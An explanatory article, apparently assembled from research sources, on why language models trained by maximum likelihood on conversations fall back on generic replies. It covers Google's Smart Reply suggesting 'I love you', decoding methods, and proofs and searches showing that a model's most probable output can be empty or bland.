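# Failure modes of language models trained by maximum likelihood on conversational data

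## How a model learns to reply from recorded conversations

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a large body of writing. If that writing consists of conversations, the program can answer a user's message with the kind of reply a person might send. Researchers have built such programs since the early 2010s. Many of them write fluent sentences but fall back on the same few phrases, or repeat themselves, when a message has many possible answers. The best-known case is a 2015 prototype of Google's email assistant Smart Reply, which suggested "I love you" in answer to almost any email.

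The model learns from message-reply pairs, each made up of what one person wrote and what another wrote back. An invented example is the message "Lunch on Friday?" with the reply "Sounds good".

### Where the pairs come from

Twitter was an early source of recorded conversations. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, trace the approach to work by Ritter and colleagues in 2011, who collected 1.3 million pairs of tweets and used a method from machine translation to turn a message into a reply. In one pair, someone making soup writes that it smells gorgeous, and the other person bets that it looks delicious too. Ritter and colleagues noticed that a reply, unlike a translation, doesn't have to mean the same as the original, so a message has a far wider range of possible replies than a sentence has of translations. Twitter's length limit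 also kept tweets short, which, according to *Towards Automated Customer Support* (2018), made them particularly suitable for fitting conversational models.

Next, *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) used 30 million tokens of IT helpdesk chats and 62 million sentences of film subtitles. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model predicts one token at a time. Because subtitle files do not mark who is speaking, Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as the reply to the sentence before it, so in some pairs the same character speaks both sentences.

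The Smart Reply system was trained on email. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe a set of 238 million messages, of which 153 million had received no reply and about 85 million had. Before training, software removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted text, and replaced personal names and rare words with placeholders.

### From pairs to probabilities

The simplest way to learn from such data would be to count how often each reply follows each message. This breaks down quickly, because people seldom write the same thing twice. In a sample of 10 million short email replies, of perhaps ten tokens at most, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. So the model has to build up the probability of a whole reply from smaller parts, and the parts are tokens. Write *m* for the message and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the tokens of the reply. Then

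p(reply | m) = p(r₁ | m) × p(r₂ | m, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | m, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token, given the message and the part of the reply that already stands. The last token is always a marker that ends the reply, since a model must also predict where people stop. "Sounds good" is therefore a reply of three tokens. Suppose a model gives "Sounds" a probability of 0.4 as the opening token, gives "good" 0.8 after "Sounds", and gives the end marker 0.95 after "Sounds good". The whole reply then has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304.

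Vinyals and Le obtained these factors from a sequence-to-sequence model, a design that had come out of machine translation research the year before. A recurrent neural network reads the message one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. By the end, the hidden state summarizes the message. The same network then generates the reply. At each step it outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary (20,000 words for the helpdesk model, 100,000 for the subtitle model), takes in the next token of the reply, and updates the state again. During training, that token comes from the reply the person actually wrote, but in use there is no such reply, so the network takes in its own previous output instead.

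Training consists of adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the recorded replies become as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood training. Kannan and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as a sum over all pairs in the data:

Σ log p(reply | message)

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, which is easier to compute with, and it does not change which parameters come out best. Most software works with the same quantity under a minus sign, calls it the loss, and makes it small. With natural logarithms, the loss on the example is

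−ln 0.4 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.95 = 0.92 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 1.19

Most of the loss comes from the first token, to which the model gave the lowest probability. A training step would adjust the parameters to make "Sounds" slightly more probable after this message, which lowers the total probability of all other first tokens because the probabilities add up to 1. Over many pairs, these opposing adjustments balance when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. For example, if 40 of every 100 people who receive this message begin their reply with "Sounds", the average loss on that first token is lowest when the model gives "Sounds" a probability of exactly 0.4. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to what people wrote, not on whether a reply is useful or interesting.

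Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For the example it is e^(1.19/3), or about 1.5. Kannan and colleagues explain that a perplexity of *k* means the model has, on average, about *k* likely candidates for the next word, and that a perplexity of 1 would mean it always predicts the right one. Their email model reached 17.0 on replies it had not seen in training, against 31.4 for an older kind of model that predicts each word from at most the four before it. Vinyals and Le's subtitle model also scored 17, against 28 for the older method, and their helpdesk model scored 8, against 18 for the older method. The two scores of 17 don't show that the models are equally good, because perplexity depends on the data and on how the software splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raises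 the same problem about comparisons between present-day models.

### Choosing one output

Given a message such as "Lunch on Friday?", a trained model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a further procedure, called decoding, picks one. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) treat decoding as separate from the model, with its own aims and faults. The distinction matters because two programs with identical parameters can behave quite differently if they decode differently.

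The table below gives a complete, very small model of replies to the lunch message.

| Reply so far | Next token and its probability |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Yes 0.5, Sounds 0.4, Sorry 0.1 |
| Yes | (end) 0.4, please 0.3, definitely 0.3 |
| Sounds | good 0.8, great 0.2 |
| Sounds good | (end) 0.95, ! 0.05 |
| Sorry | busy 0.6, no 0.4 |
| any other | (end) 1.0 |

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices. Here it takes "Yes" (0.5) and then the end marker (0.4), so the output is "Yes", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The table contains a more probable reply, "Sounds good" (0.304), but greedy decoding misses it because "Sounds" is only the second most probable first token.

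The mode of the model is its most probable complete output. We can find it in this table by listing all eight replies, but a real model has too many to list. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 8 trillion sequences of three words alone. *Beam search* is the usual compromise. At each step, it extends the partial replies it has kept by every possible token, then keeps a fixed number of the best results. With a beam of two, the search first keeps "Yes" (0.5) and "Sounds" (0.4). After the second step, the two best candidates are "Sounds good" (0.32) and the finished reply "Yes" (0.20). The third step completes "Sounds good" with probability 0.304, so the search returns it. A beam of one is greedy decoding. A wider beam tends to come closer to the mode but isn't guaranteed to find it.

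*Sampling* draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, instead of searching for the best reply. Over many runs, the program's outputs would follow the model's distribution, with about 30% being "Sounds good", 20% being "Yes", and 10% beginning with "Sorry". Sampling also occasionally selects improbable tokens. Welleck and colleagues note that a model's errors are often worst among these, which can make sampled text incoherent. Variants such as nucleus sampling exclude the least probable tokens before drawing.

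*Temperature* controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The network computes a raw score for each token, the program divides the scores by the temperature τ, and a standard formula turns the results into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the total is 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the first row of the table becomes roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, so replies rarely begin with "Sorry". At τ = 2 it becomes 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, so nearly one reply in five begins with an apology. As τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as τ grows very large, all tokens become equally probable.

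### Two reasons for doubt

There are two different reasons for a model to spread its probability over several replies, and much later confusion comes from treating them as one.

Several replies to the same message can be acceptable. "Sounds good", "Yes" and "Yes please" all accept an invitation to lunch, and a model with perfect knowledge of the person's plans and habits still could not predict which one they will use. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) call this intrinsic uncertainty, which others call aleatoric uncertainty. They measured it by collecting several human answers to the same input and counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. Translation scored much higher than grammar correction, where a sentence has fewer acceptable corrections. In grammar correction,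 beam search always found the mode (the model's most probable output) once the beam was wider than ten. In translation, it still missed the mode for more than a fifth of the sentences with a beam of 500. Stahlberg and colleagues did not test dialogue, but if Ritter and colleagues were right that replies vary more than translations, one would expect dialogue to have even higher intrinsic uncertainty.

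The other reason is missing information. Suppose the message is "Who won last night's match?" There is one correct answer, but a model whose training data ended a year ago has no record of it, so its probability may spread over the names of both teams. This is epistemic uncertainty, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives recent events and niche technical facts as typical cases. Unlike intrinsic uncertainty, it can be reduced, either with more training data or by letting the program look the result up.

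The probabilities alone do not show why a model spreads them over several replies. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that a model's distribution tends to flatten when it lacks the answer, but that a model with the answer may also produce several valid responses, because there are several ways to phrase it. If the program picks at random among good replies to the lunch message, any of them will do, but if it picks at random between two football teams, it will be wrong about half the time.

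Some cases fall in between. A model cannot determine from the message whether the person is free on Friday. More training on other people's emails would not help, but access to the person's calendar would. Ou and colleagues consider the division into two kinds too crude for language models, and sort the sources of variation into the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure. The older division is still useful for conversation, but where the line falls between the two kinds depends on what information the model receives.

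### From dialogue models to assistants

Most dialogue models from roughly 2015 to 2020 were trained only in the way described above. Over those years, the amount of text and the design of the network changed. Galetzka and colleagues recount that Serban and colleagues in 2016 trained a model first on 5.5 million pairs from subtitles, then on a smaller set of film dialogues, which lowered its perplexity from 35.63 to 27.09. A few years later, the winning entry in a competition for chat models started from GPT, a network that OpenAI had trained to predict general text, and continued its training on the competition's dialogues. It reached a perplexity of 16.28, compared with 29.01 for recurrent sequence-to-sequence models. Both improvements are large, but they show only that the models became better at predicting what people write.

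Present-day assistants begin in the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a first phase, called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict how a document such as a book, a piece of code or a forum conversation continues. The objective is again a sum of log probabilities, but the model is given the earlier part of the document instead of a message. Developers still track perplexity, which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls the company's primary measure of progress in pre-training. It gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models.

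Developers then post-train the model, a phase that most earlier dialogue models lacked. They give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's responses better fit the developers' preferences, for instance by reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and weakening harmful ones. An odd habit in a current assistant may therefore come from the text it learned to predict or from the preferences applied in post-training, and it takes evidence to tell which.

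Two failures in particular need explaining. One is the stock reply, a short, common answer that fits almost any message. When Vinyals and Le asked their subtitle model what the purpose of emotions was, it output "i don't know", which would have fit most of their other questions equally well. The other is the repetition loop, in which a model keeps producing the same or nearly the same text. Welleck and colleagues associate this failure especially with greedy decoding.

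## The email assistant that suggested "I love you"

Google published both the faults of its Smart Reply prototype and the design that corrected them, so the case is an unusually detailed example of how stock replies arise in a real product. Google released Smart Reply in November 2015 as part of Inbox, an email app. The app showed up to three short replies below some incoming emails, and the user could send one with a tap or edit it first. Kannan and colleagues had found that about a quarter of email replies were no longer than 20 tokens, so short suggestions could in principle cover a good share of replies. By 2016, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

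### From an incoming email to three suggestions

Each email first went to a trigger model, a neural network that estimated whether the recipient would answer from a mobile device. The team trained it on both answered and unanswered emails, which is why they had collected the 153 million unanswered messages. Its inputs were words and short phrases from the email and facts about the sender, such as whether they were in the recipient's address book or had received a reply from the recipient before. The trigger let through about 11% of messages. The others got no suggestions, either because they needed no reply or because a short reply would be inadequate, as with open-ended questions and sensitive topics. Given a random answered email and a random unanswered one, the trigger scored the answered one higher about 85% of the time.

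Emails that passed went to the recurrent network that scored replies, which had a perplexity of 17.0. Without constraints, such a network can output any sequence of words, including ones with bad grammar or a tone too familiar for most recipients, so the team restricted it to a list of approved replies. The program ran a beam search, keeping at each step only partial replies that could still grow into a reply on the list. The search found the highest-scoring reply on the list for 93% of messages with a beam of 16, and for 99% with a beam of 128. When a stock reply ranked first, the cause was therefore almost always the network's probabilities, rather than the search missing a more probable reply.

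The team built the approved list from the few million most frequent sentences in the email data. A parser reduced near-duplicates such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" to one form. The team then defined about 100 groups of replies by hand, each with a few example sentences, and an algorithm added other sentences that shared words and phrases with them. Repeated rounds uncovered up to five times as many groups. Finally, human raters checked whether the leading sentences in each group belonged there.

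In the last step, the program chose which replies to show. It went down the ranking and skipped any reply from the same group as one it had already picked, so that "Yes, I'll be there" and "I will be there" would not both appear.

### What the prototype suggested

The prototype lacked some of these safeguards. Greg Corrado, a co-author of the Smart Reply paper, recalls in Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) that the three most probable replies were often the same idea in different words, such as "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." The prototype also tended to suggest "I love you" in response to "seemingly anything".

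Accounts differ on how common the suggestion "I love you" was, and nobody published a count. *Computer, respond to this email* (Miklós, 2015), the product announcement, calls it "a common suggestion" during tests at Google. A 2015 article in *The New Yorker*, quoted in The Awl's *Love Communicated*, calls it the most common one.

Another odd candidate was "Sent from my iPhone", which iPhones add to the end of emails by default. According to 9to5Google, Google told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2018 that the algorithm had identified the line as a popular response, but engineers fixed the problem before users could see the suggestion. The software that stripped sign-offs from the training data presumably missed this line at first. Maximum likelihood training treats any such line left in the data as part of the reply, even though nobody typed it.

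### Safe bets and affectionate testers

According to Corrado, the network suggested "I love you" because the team had trained it to generate likely replies. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are very common in email, and the system used them "as a safe bet if it was unsure".

The *New Yorker* article gives a different explanation, from a Google employee named Gawley. Gawley said the team was puzzled until it turned out that "our internal testers are very affectionate" and that people at Google often say "I love you". The puzzlement is understandable, since Google's privacy rules kept the engineers from reading the emails and let them see only statistics on sentences that many users had written.

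Both explanations can be true, because Gawley's covers why the phrase was frequent and Corrado's covers what the network did with a frequent phrase. But affectionate testers alone would not have produced the fault. A network that matched replies to messages well would have suggested "I love you" for emails from partners and parents but not for emails from colleagues. Only something like Corrado's safe bet explains why the phrase turned up everywhere.

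According to the *New Yorker* article, the network also had no information about the relationship between sender and recipient. If an email reads "Landed safely, see you tomorrow", "I love you" may be a likely answer when the sender is the recipient's husband and an alarming one when the sender is a client, but the text is the same in both cases. In the released system, the trigger model used some facts about the sender, while the scoring network worked from the text of the message.

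Corrado's account does not depend on Google's staff being unusual. Kannan and colleagues drew their data from a sample of email accounts, and their examples of the most frequent messages are "thanks, i love you, sounds good", the same three that Corrado names. If those accounts belonged mostly to ordinary users, "I love you" was common well outside Google, and the testers' habits would explain at most why it came up so often in the company's own tests.

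Miklós and Corrado also give different accounts of the fix. Miklós thanks staff for their feedback, while Corrado describes a change to the scoring. The two accounts are compatible, since staff who could see the suggestions in their own inboxes were better able to report the fault than engineers who could not read the data.

### How far frequency alone goes

Suggesting common replies works better than it sounds. Kannan and colleagues took emails whose real reply was on the approved list and measured how often different methods ranked that reply near the top.

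| Ranking method | Real reply in top 10 | Real reply in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| Most frequent replies first | 32.1% | 36.8% |
| Classifier using the email's words, without their order | 34.5% | 42.5% |
| Smart Reply network | 48.3% | 57.9% |

The frequency method ignores the email and suggests the same ten replies every time. For almost a third of the emails, one of those ten is what the person actually wrote. A network that learned only how popular each reply is would therefore score far above chance. The classifier, which does use the email's words, includes the person's actual reply in its top ten only 2.4 percentage points more often than the frequency method.

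The recurrent network does considerably better, so it clearly uses information from the message. But the real reply is still missing from its top ten more than half the time. The comparison also favours raw probability by design, because it scores a method on how well it guesses what people wrote, not on whether three suggestions together give the user a useful choice.

Lengthening the list from ten replies to twenty adds 4.7 percentage points for the frequency method and 9.6 for the network. Beyond a small core of very common replies, people write many different things, so lengthening a fixed list soon stops helping much. In daily use, Smart Reply offered about 12,900 different suggestions, and users picked 4,115 of them at least once.

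### The penalty for replies that fit anything

To get rid of "I love you", the team adjusted each reply's score by a measure of its prior probability, which is how likely the reply is before considering the message. A common reply must then fit the message especially well to rank high. Kannan and colleagues show the effect on one message, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?"

| Rank | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
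|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, I'll be there. | Sure, I'll be there. |
| 2 | Yes, I will be there. | Yes, I can. |
| 3 | I'll be there. | Yes, I can be there. |
| 4 | Yes, I can. | Yes, I'll be there. |
| 5 | What time? | Sure, I can be there. |
| 6 | I'll be there! | Yeah, I can. |
| 7 | I will be there. | Yeah, I'll be there. |
| 8 | Sure, I'll be there. | Sure, I can. |
| 9 | Yes, I can be there. | Yes. I can. |
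| 10 | Yes! | Yes, I will be there. |

With the penalty, "Yes!", which would answer almost any request, drops out of the top ten, and "Yes, I can", which answers the question "Can you", rises from fourth place to second. The change is modest and does not add variety. "What time?", the only reply that did not accept the invitation, also drops out, leaving ten that all accept it. The paper does not separately report how the penalty affected clicks, so the evidence for it is this example and Corrado's statement that it made the assistant less loving and far more useful.

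Variety had to come from the diversity step. When the team switched that step off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the rate at which users clicked a suggestion fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, which would take a 10% click rate, for example, to about 9.3%. Kannan and colleagues call the diversity step crucial, and note that 20% of the suggestions people used came from the third position, which usually held a reply chosen for variety. That share is weak evidence that the step is crucial, because some users would pick the third suggestion whatever it was. The experiment is better evidence, and it shows a moderate benefit.

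### The lean towards yes

The network also tended strongly to produce positive replies. Replies like "I can't make it" typically got low scores, even where declining was a reasonable answer. Kannan and colleagues suspect this reflects how people write emails. Positive replies may be more common, and people who decline may choose less direct wording.

Indirect wording could keep refusals out of the top-ranked replies even if many people decline. Suppose 60% of people accept an invitation, split evenly among three standard phrases, and 40% decline, split evenly among ten different excuses. Each acceptance phrase then has a probability of 20% and each excuse 4%, so the three most probable replies are all acceptances.

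The team addressed this with a rule that replaced the third suggestion with a negative reply if at least one of the top two was clearly affirmative (for instance, it began with "Yes" or "Sure") and none of the three was negative. To find the negative reply, the program ran the network again on only the negative replies in the approved list. For the meeting message, the final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." A similar rule added a positive reply when all the leading candidates were negative. The 7.5% figure covers the whole diversity step, so we can't tell from it how much the forced negative reply contributed.

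Smart Reply's suggestions still leaned positive after the fix. In *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) tested the live system in May 2022 with old emails from the energy company Enron, made public through a court case. They set up 150 Gmail accounts to stand in for Enron employees, sent the original emails to them and recorded Google's suggestions. They had both suggestions and a real reply for 3,406 emails. A program that rates the tone of text classed 81.2% of the suggestions as positive, and it classed human replies as negative twice as often as suggestions. In one case the employee had answered "I do not want my name in the article", while Smart Reply offered "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me."

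These figures measure tone, whereas the 2016 rule looked for clear affirmatives. "Thanks, I'll take a look" sounds friendly without agreeing to anything, so the rule could easily miss it. The suggestions were also too short to leave much room for a tactful refusal, averaging 3.2 words, while the first sentence of the human replies averaged 10.1. Shay and colleagues gave the same task to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write freely, and its replies were closer to the human ones in both length and tone.

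Positive suggestions can make what people write more positive. Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 299 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a chat app. Each pair was randomly assigned to see suggestions from a Google reply model, only positive suggestions, only negative ones, or none. Conversations with Google's suggestions or the positive set had a more positive tone than conversations with negative suggestions or none. Tone did not differ significantly between Google's suggestions and the positive set. Google's ordinary suggestions therefore had an effect much closer to that of the positive set than the negative one, though the result doesn't prove that the first two effects are equal.

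### The opposite fault in the 2017 version

In 2017 Google replaced the scoring network, mainly to save computation. The old one read each email and built each reply word by word. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) describes this as computationally demanding even on Google's infrastructure. The new model turned the email into one list of numbers and each approved reply into another. It scored each pair by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Google could compute the lists for all approved replies in advance.

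Training also changed. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) trained the model on batches of, for example, 50 emails with their replies, so that each email scored high with its own reply and low with the other 49. A common reply such as "Thanks" often appears in a batch as the answer to another email, so this training repeatedly lowers its score. The new network favoured replies that were too specific and often too long, instead of the generic ones the old network had favoured.

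Henderson and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for common replies:

final score = S(message, reply) + α log p(reply)

Here S is the score from the trained model, p(reply) is the probability a separate language model assigns to the reply without seeing the message, and α sets the size of the bonus. For "Did you manage to print the document?", the system without the bonus suggested "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With the bonus, it suggested "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't."

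Users clicked the more generic replies more often. Without the bonus, the new system's click rate was 67% of the old system's. The bonus alone raised it to 88%. Sampling the training data better and using additional information, such as the subject line, raised it to 104%. Further changes cut the response time to 1% of the old system's without lowering the click rate.

This result complicates Kannan and colleagues' finding from user studies that suggestions are most useful when they are highly specific to the message. "Yes, I did" would answer thousands of questions, but it is also what many people want to send when someone asks whether they printed a document. "I love you" was a bad suggestion because it rarely suited the email, and a reply can be common without that problem. Henderson and colleagues set α through experiments with live users, so they could adjust how generic the suggestions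 were based on what people clicked.

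## Why the most likely reply is a generic one

A stock reply can be a model's most probable reply to a message even when nearly everyone who receives it would write something else. This happens when the specific replies people write all differ from one another, while the stock replies use the same few words. It can happen without any flaw in training, although flaws can make it worse.

### A vague message and a clear question

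Suppose an email says "Thinking of you this week", and a model has learned exactly how often people send each possible reply. Ninety percent of recipients write about their own situation, for instance "Surgery went well, home on Friday". They are split equally among 180 different replies, so each reply has a probability of only 0.5%. Another 6% write "Thanks!" and 4% write "I love you".

Suppose a different email asks "Can you do 3pm?" Half of its recipients answer "Yes", 40% answer "No", and the two stock replies have the same shares as before.

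| Reply | "Thinking of you this week" | "Can you do 3pm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable specific reply | 0.5% | 50% ("Yes") |
| Next specific reply | 0.5% | 40% ("No") |
| "Thanks!" | 6% | 6% |
| "I love you" | 4% | 4% |
| All specific replies together | 90% | 90% |

For the vague email, "Thanks!" is the most likely reply, twelve times as probable as any specific reply, and "I love you" is second. An assistant that offers three suggestions would show both, followed by one of the 180 specific replies. For the question about 3pm, "Yes" and "No" are the most likely replies, although the stock replies are exactly as probable as before. The two emails differ only in how many specific replies share the remaining 90% of the probability.

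If a share *S* of people write specific replies, spread evenly over *k* different ones, each has probability *S*/*k*. A stock reply with probability *q* is more likely than any of them when *k* is greater than *S*/*q*. For "Thanks!", *S*/*q* is 0.9/0.06 = 15, so sixteen different specific replies are enough.

As with the refusals that Smart Reply seldom suggested, the probability of a meaning is divided among its possible wordings. Suppose 50% of the people invited to a 3pm meeting accept and 40% decline, with each group split evenly among ten phrasings. Each acceptance then has a probability of 5% and each refusal 4%. If another 6% reply "Thanks!", that is the most likely reply.

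Missing information can have the same effect. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of email. Each kind has a different typical reply, which 60% of people send, and for every kind another 10% of people send "Thanks!" A model that recognises the kind gives its typical reply a probability of 60%. A model that can't tell the kinds apart averages over them, so it gives each typical reply 6% and "Thanks!" 10%. "Thanks!" is then the most likely reply to every email, even though it isn't the most common reply to any one kind. This fits Greg Corrado's remark that the Smart Reply network used common phrases as a safe bet when it was unsure.

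### The best guess and a random draw

"Thanks!" is the best reply to the vague email if a program scores a point only for guessing a person's exact words. It matches them 6% of the time, and no other reply does so more than 4% of the time. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, point out that taking the mode is the best rule under this all-or-nothing scoring. But the scoring suits conversation badly, because a reply that means the same as the person's but is worded differently scores no more than nonsense.

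Sampling from the same probabilities produces very different replies. For 1,000 emails like the vague one, always choosing the most likely reply gives "Thanks!" every time. Sampling gives "Thanks!" about 60 times, "I love you" about 40 times and specific replies about 900 times, matching the proportions in which people write them.

For any single email, though, sampling is the worse guess. The chance that a random draw matches the recipient's own reply is the sum of the squared probabilities:

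180 × 0.005² + 0.06² + 0.04² ≈ 0.0097

A sampled reply has about a 1% chance of a match, compared with 6% for the mode. Most sampled replies would be specific and wrong, like "Surgery went well" for someone who had no surgery. For the question about 3pm, the chance of a match is about 42% with sampling and 50% with the mode, so the choice of method makes a much smaller relative difference.

The most probable output becomes less like ordinary outputs as length increases. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, yet that result would look suspicious. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails, but there are about 10²⁹ sequences with that many heads. Their combined probability is about 8%, compared with about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ for 100 heads.

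*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for text, between the mode, which is the single most likely sequence, and a typical sample. A random draw almost never produces the mode. It usually falls in what information theory calls the typical set, where the probability per token is close to the average for the language. The mode lies outside that set and tends to be flat or repetitive.

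### A perfectly trained model with a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give a short proof of this point in *MAP's not dead yet*. They ask how much bad text a training set can contain before a bad output becomes the most likely output of a model that has learned the data perfectly.

Suppose there are *N* good outputs for an input, all equally probable, and *M* bad ones, also equally probable. A share ε of the training examples is bad. Then

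probability of each good output = (1 − ε)/N

probability of each bad output = ε/M

A bad output is the mode when ε/M is greater than (1 − ε)/N. Multiplying both sides by *MN* gives εN > M − εM, and therefore

ε > M/(M + N)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 possible bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, or one third. When 30% of the examples are bad, each good translation has a probability of 3.5% and each bad output 3%, so the mode is still good. At 40%, the probabilities are 3% and 4%, so the mode is bad.

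Yoshida and colleagues suppose that the abstract of a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A text has that many versions if it has only 100 places where the writer could choose between two equally good words. With 10 bad outputs, the threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is still about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good abstract. Sampling from the same model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

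More accurate training cannot help, because the bad mode is in the data that the model has to match. The proof requires only a small set of outputs that recur word for word, as stock replies do. The outputs don't have to be errors. With two stock replies and 180 specific ones, the threshold is 2/182, or about 1.1%. In the email example, 10% of people send a stock reply, which is about nine times the threshold.

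Other kinds of noise harm samples but not the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A random draw contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the probability that every word is wrong.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. So neither sampling nor taking the mode is safe in general. The mode works poorly for conversation because good replies vary so much.

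### Exact searches for the mode

The proof shows that a bad mode can arise without any error in the model. Whether real models have bad modes is an empirical question, and beam search can't settle it because it often misses the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe a search that always finds the mode in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Their program starts from the result of a beam search and explores the alternatives, abandoning any partial output whose probability has fallen below that of the best complete output so far. Each further token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, so an abandoned output could never have overtaken the best one. The best complete output at the end is therefore certain to be the mode.

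A search for an English-to-German translation model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences returned an empty output for 51.8% of them. The same was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The empty output is like a stock reply in an extreme form, since it is the same for every input and conveys nothing about any of them.

The usual decoding methods hid the problem because they often failed to find the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of sentences and beam search with a beam of ten missed it for 57.7%, and neither ever returned an empty translation. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while exact search scored 2.1. Smart Reply didn't have this protection because its beam search rarely missed the most probable reply.

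Yoshida and colleagues later applied the same kind of search to a Chinese-to-English translation model, a small GPT-2 that completed stories, and LLaMA-7B, a general text predictor with 7 billion parameters. They also tested Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on example answers to users' requests.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base (Stahlberg and Byrne) | English–German translation | 51.8% |
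| Transformer Big (Stahlberg and Byrne) | English–German translation | 25.8% |
| MarianMT (Yoshida and colleagues) | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters (Yoshida and colleagues) | Last sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B (Yoshida and colleagues) | Written instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (Yoshida and colleagues) | Written instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (Yoshida and colleagues) | Written instructions | 7.7% |

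The empty output can be a model's single most likely output and still be improbable. LLaMA-7B typically gave it a probability of about 0.011%, so sampling would rarely produce it. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model gave the empty output a probability of about 0.037% and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." about 0.007%. The sentence is a good translation, but the model divides probability among many good translations, and the sentence's probability is the product of a dozen token probabilities.

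Two patterns in the results support this explanation. First, the translation model's mode was empty more often for longer inputs, even though the model gave the empty output a lower probability for those inputs. The number of good translations evidently grew faster than the probability of the empty output fell. Second, most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer, while the prompts for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally open-ended.

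The larger models also had other kinds of bad modes. LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output", which appears to be left over from its training data.

Researchers disagree about whether a bad mode shows that something is wrong with the model. Stahlberg and Byrne take the empty translations as evidence that such models don't account for whether a translation conveys the content of the source. When they excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the modes were still less than half as long as the source, so the problem wasn't limited to empty outputs. The proof by Yoshida and colleagues weakens this inference, since a perfect model could have the same modes, but it doesn't rule out model error. The GPT-2 story model gave the empty output a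 probability of four or five in ten thousand, although its story data were much cleaner than translation data. Yoshida and colleagues call this a model error, probably left over from GPT-2's earlier training.

However, probable outputs aren't inherently bad. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output at a length of up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations and story endings were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length left room for a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne got a similar result by fixing the length to match the human translation. On about half of their test sentences, exact search then scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above ordinary beam search's 37.0.

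Fixing the length doesn't rule out a copy of the prompt, so Yoshida and colleagues added a classifier that steered LLaMA-7B's beam search away from low-quality outputs. Human raters preferred the steered output in 55.0% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 30.5%. The model had assigned a few bad outputs higher probability than many good ones.

### Making translation behave like dialogue

Exact searches on translation models don't show whether the same mechanism produces stock replies in conversation. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested this by giving each sentence in translation data a wide range of possible partners, as Ritter and colleagues had noticed in dialogue. Wei and colleagues shuffled the German sentences among some or all of 5.8 million English–German pairs, so that an English sentence no longer determined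 its partner. They kept the network and its settings the same.

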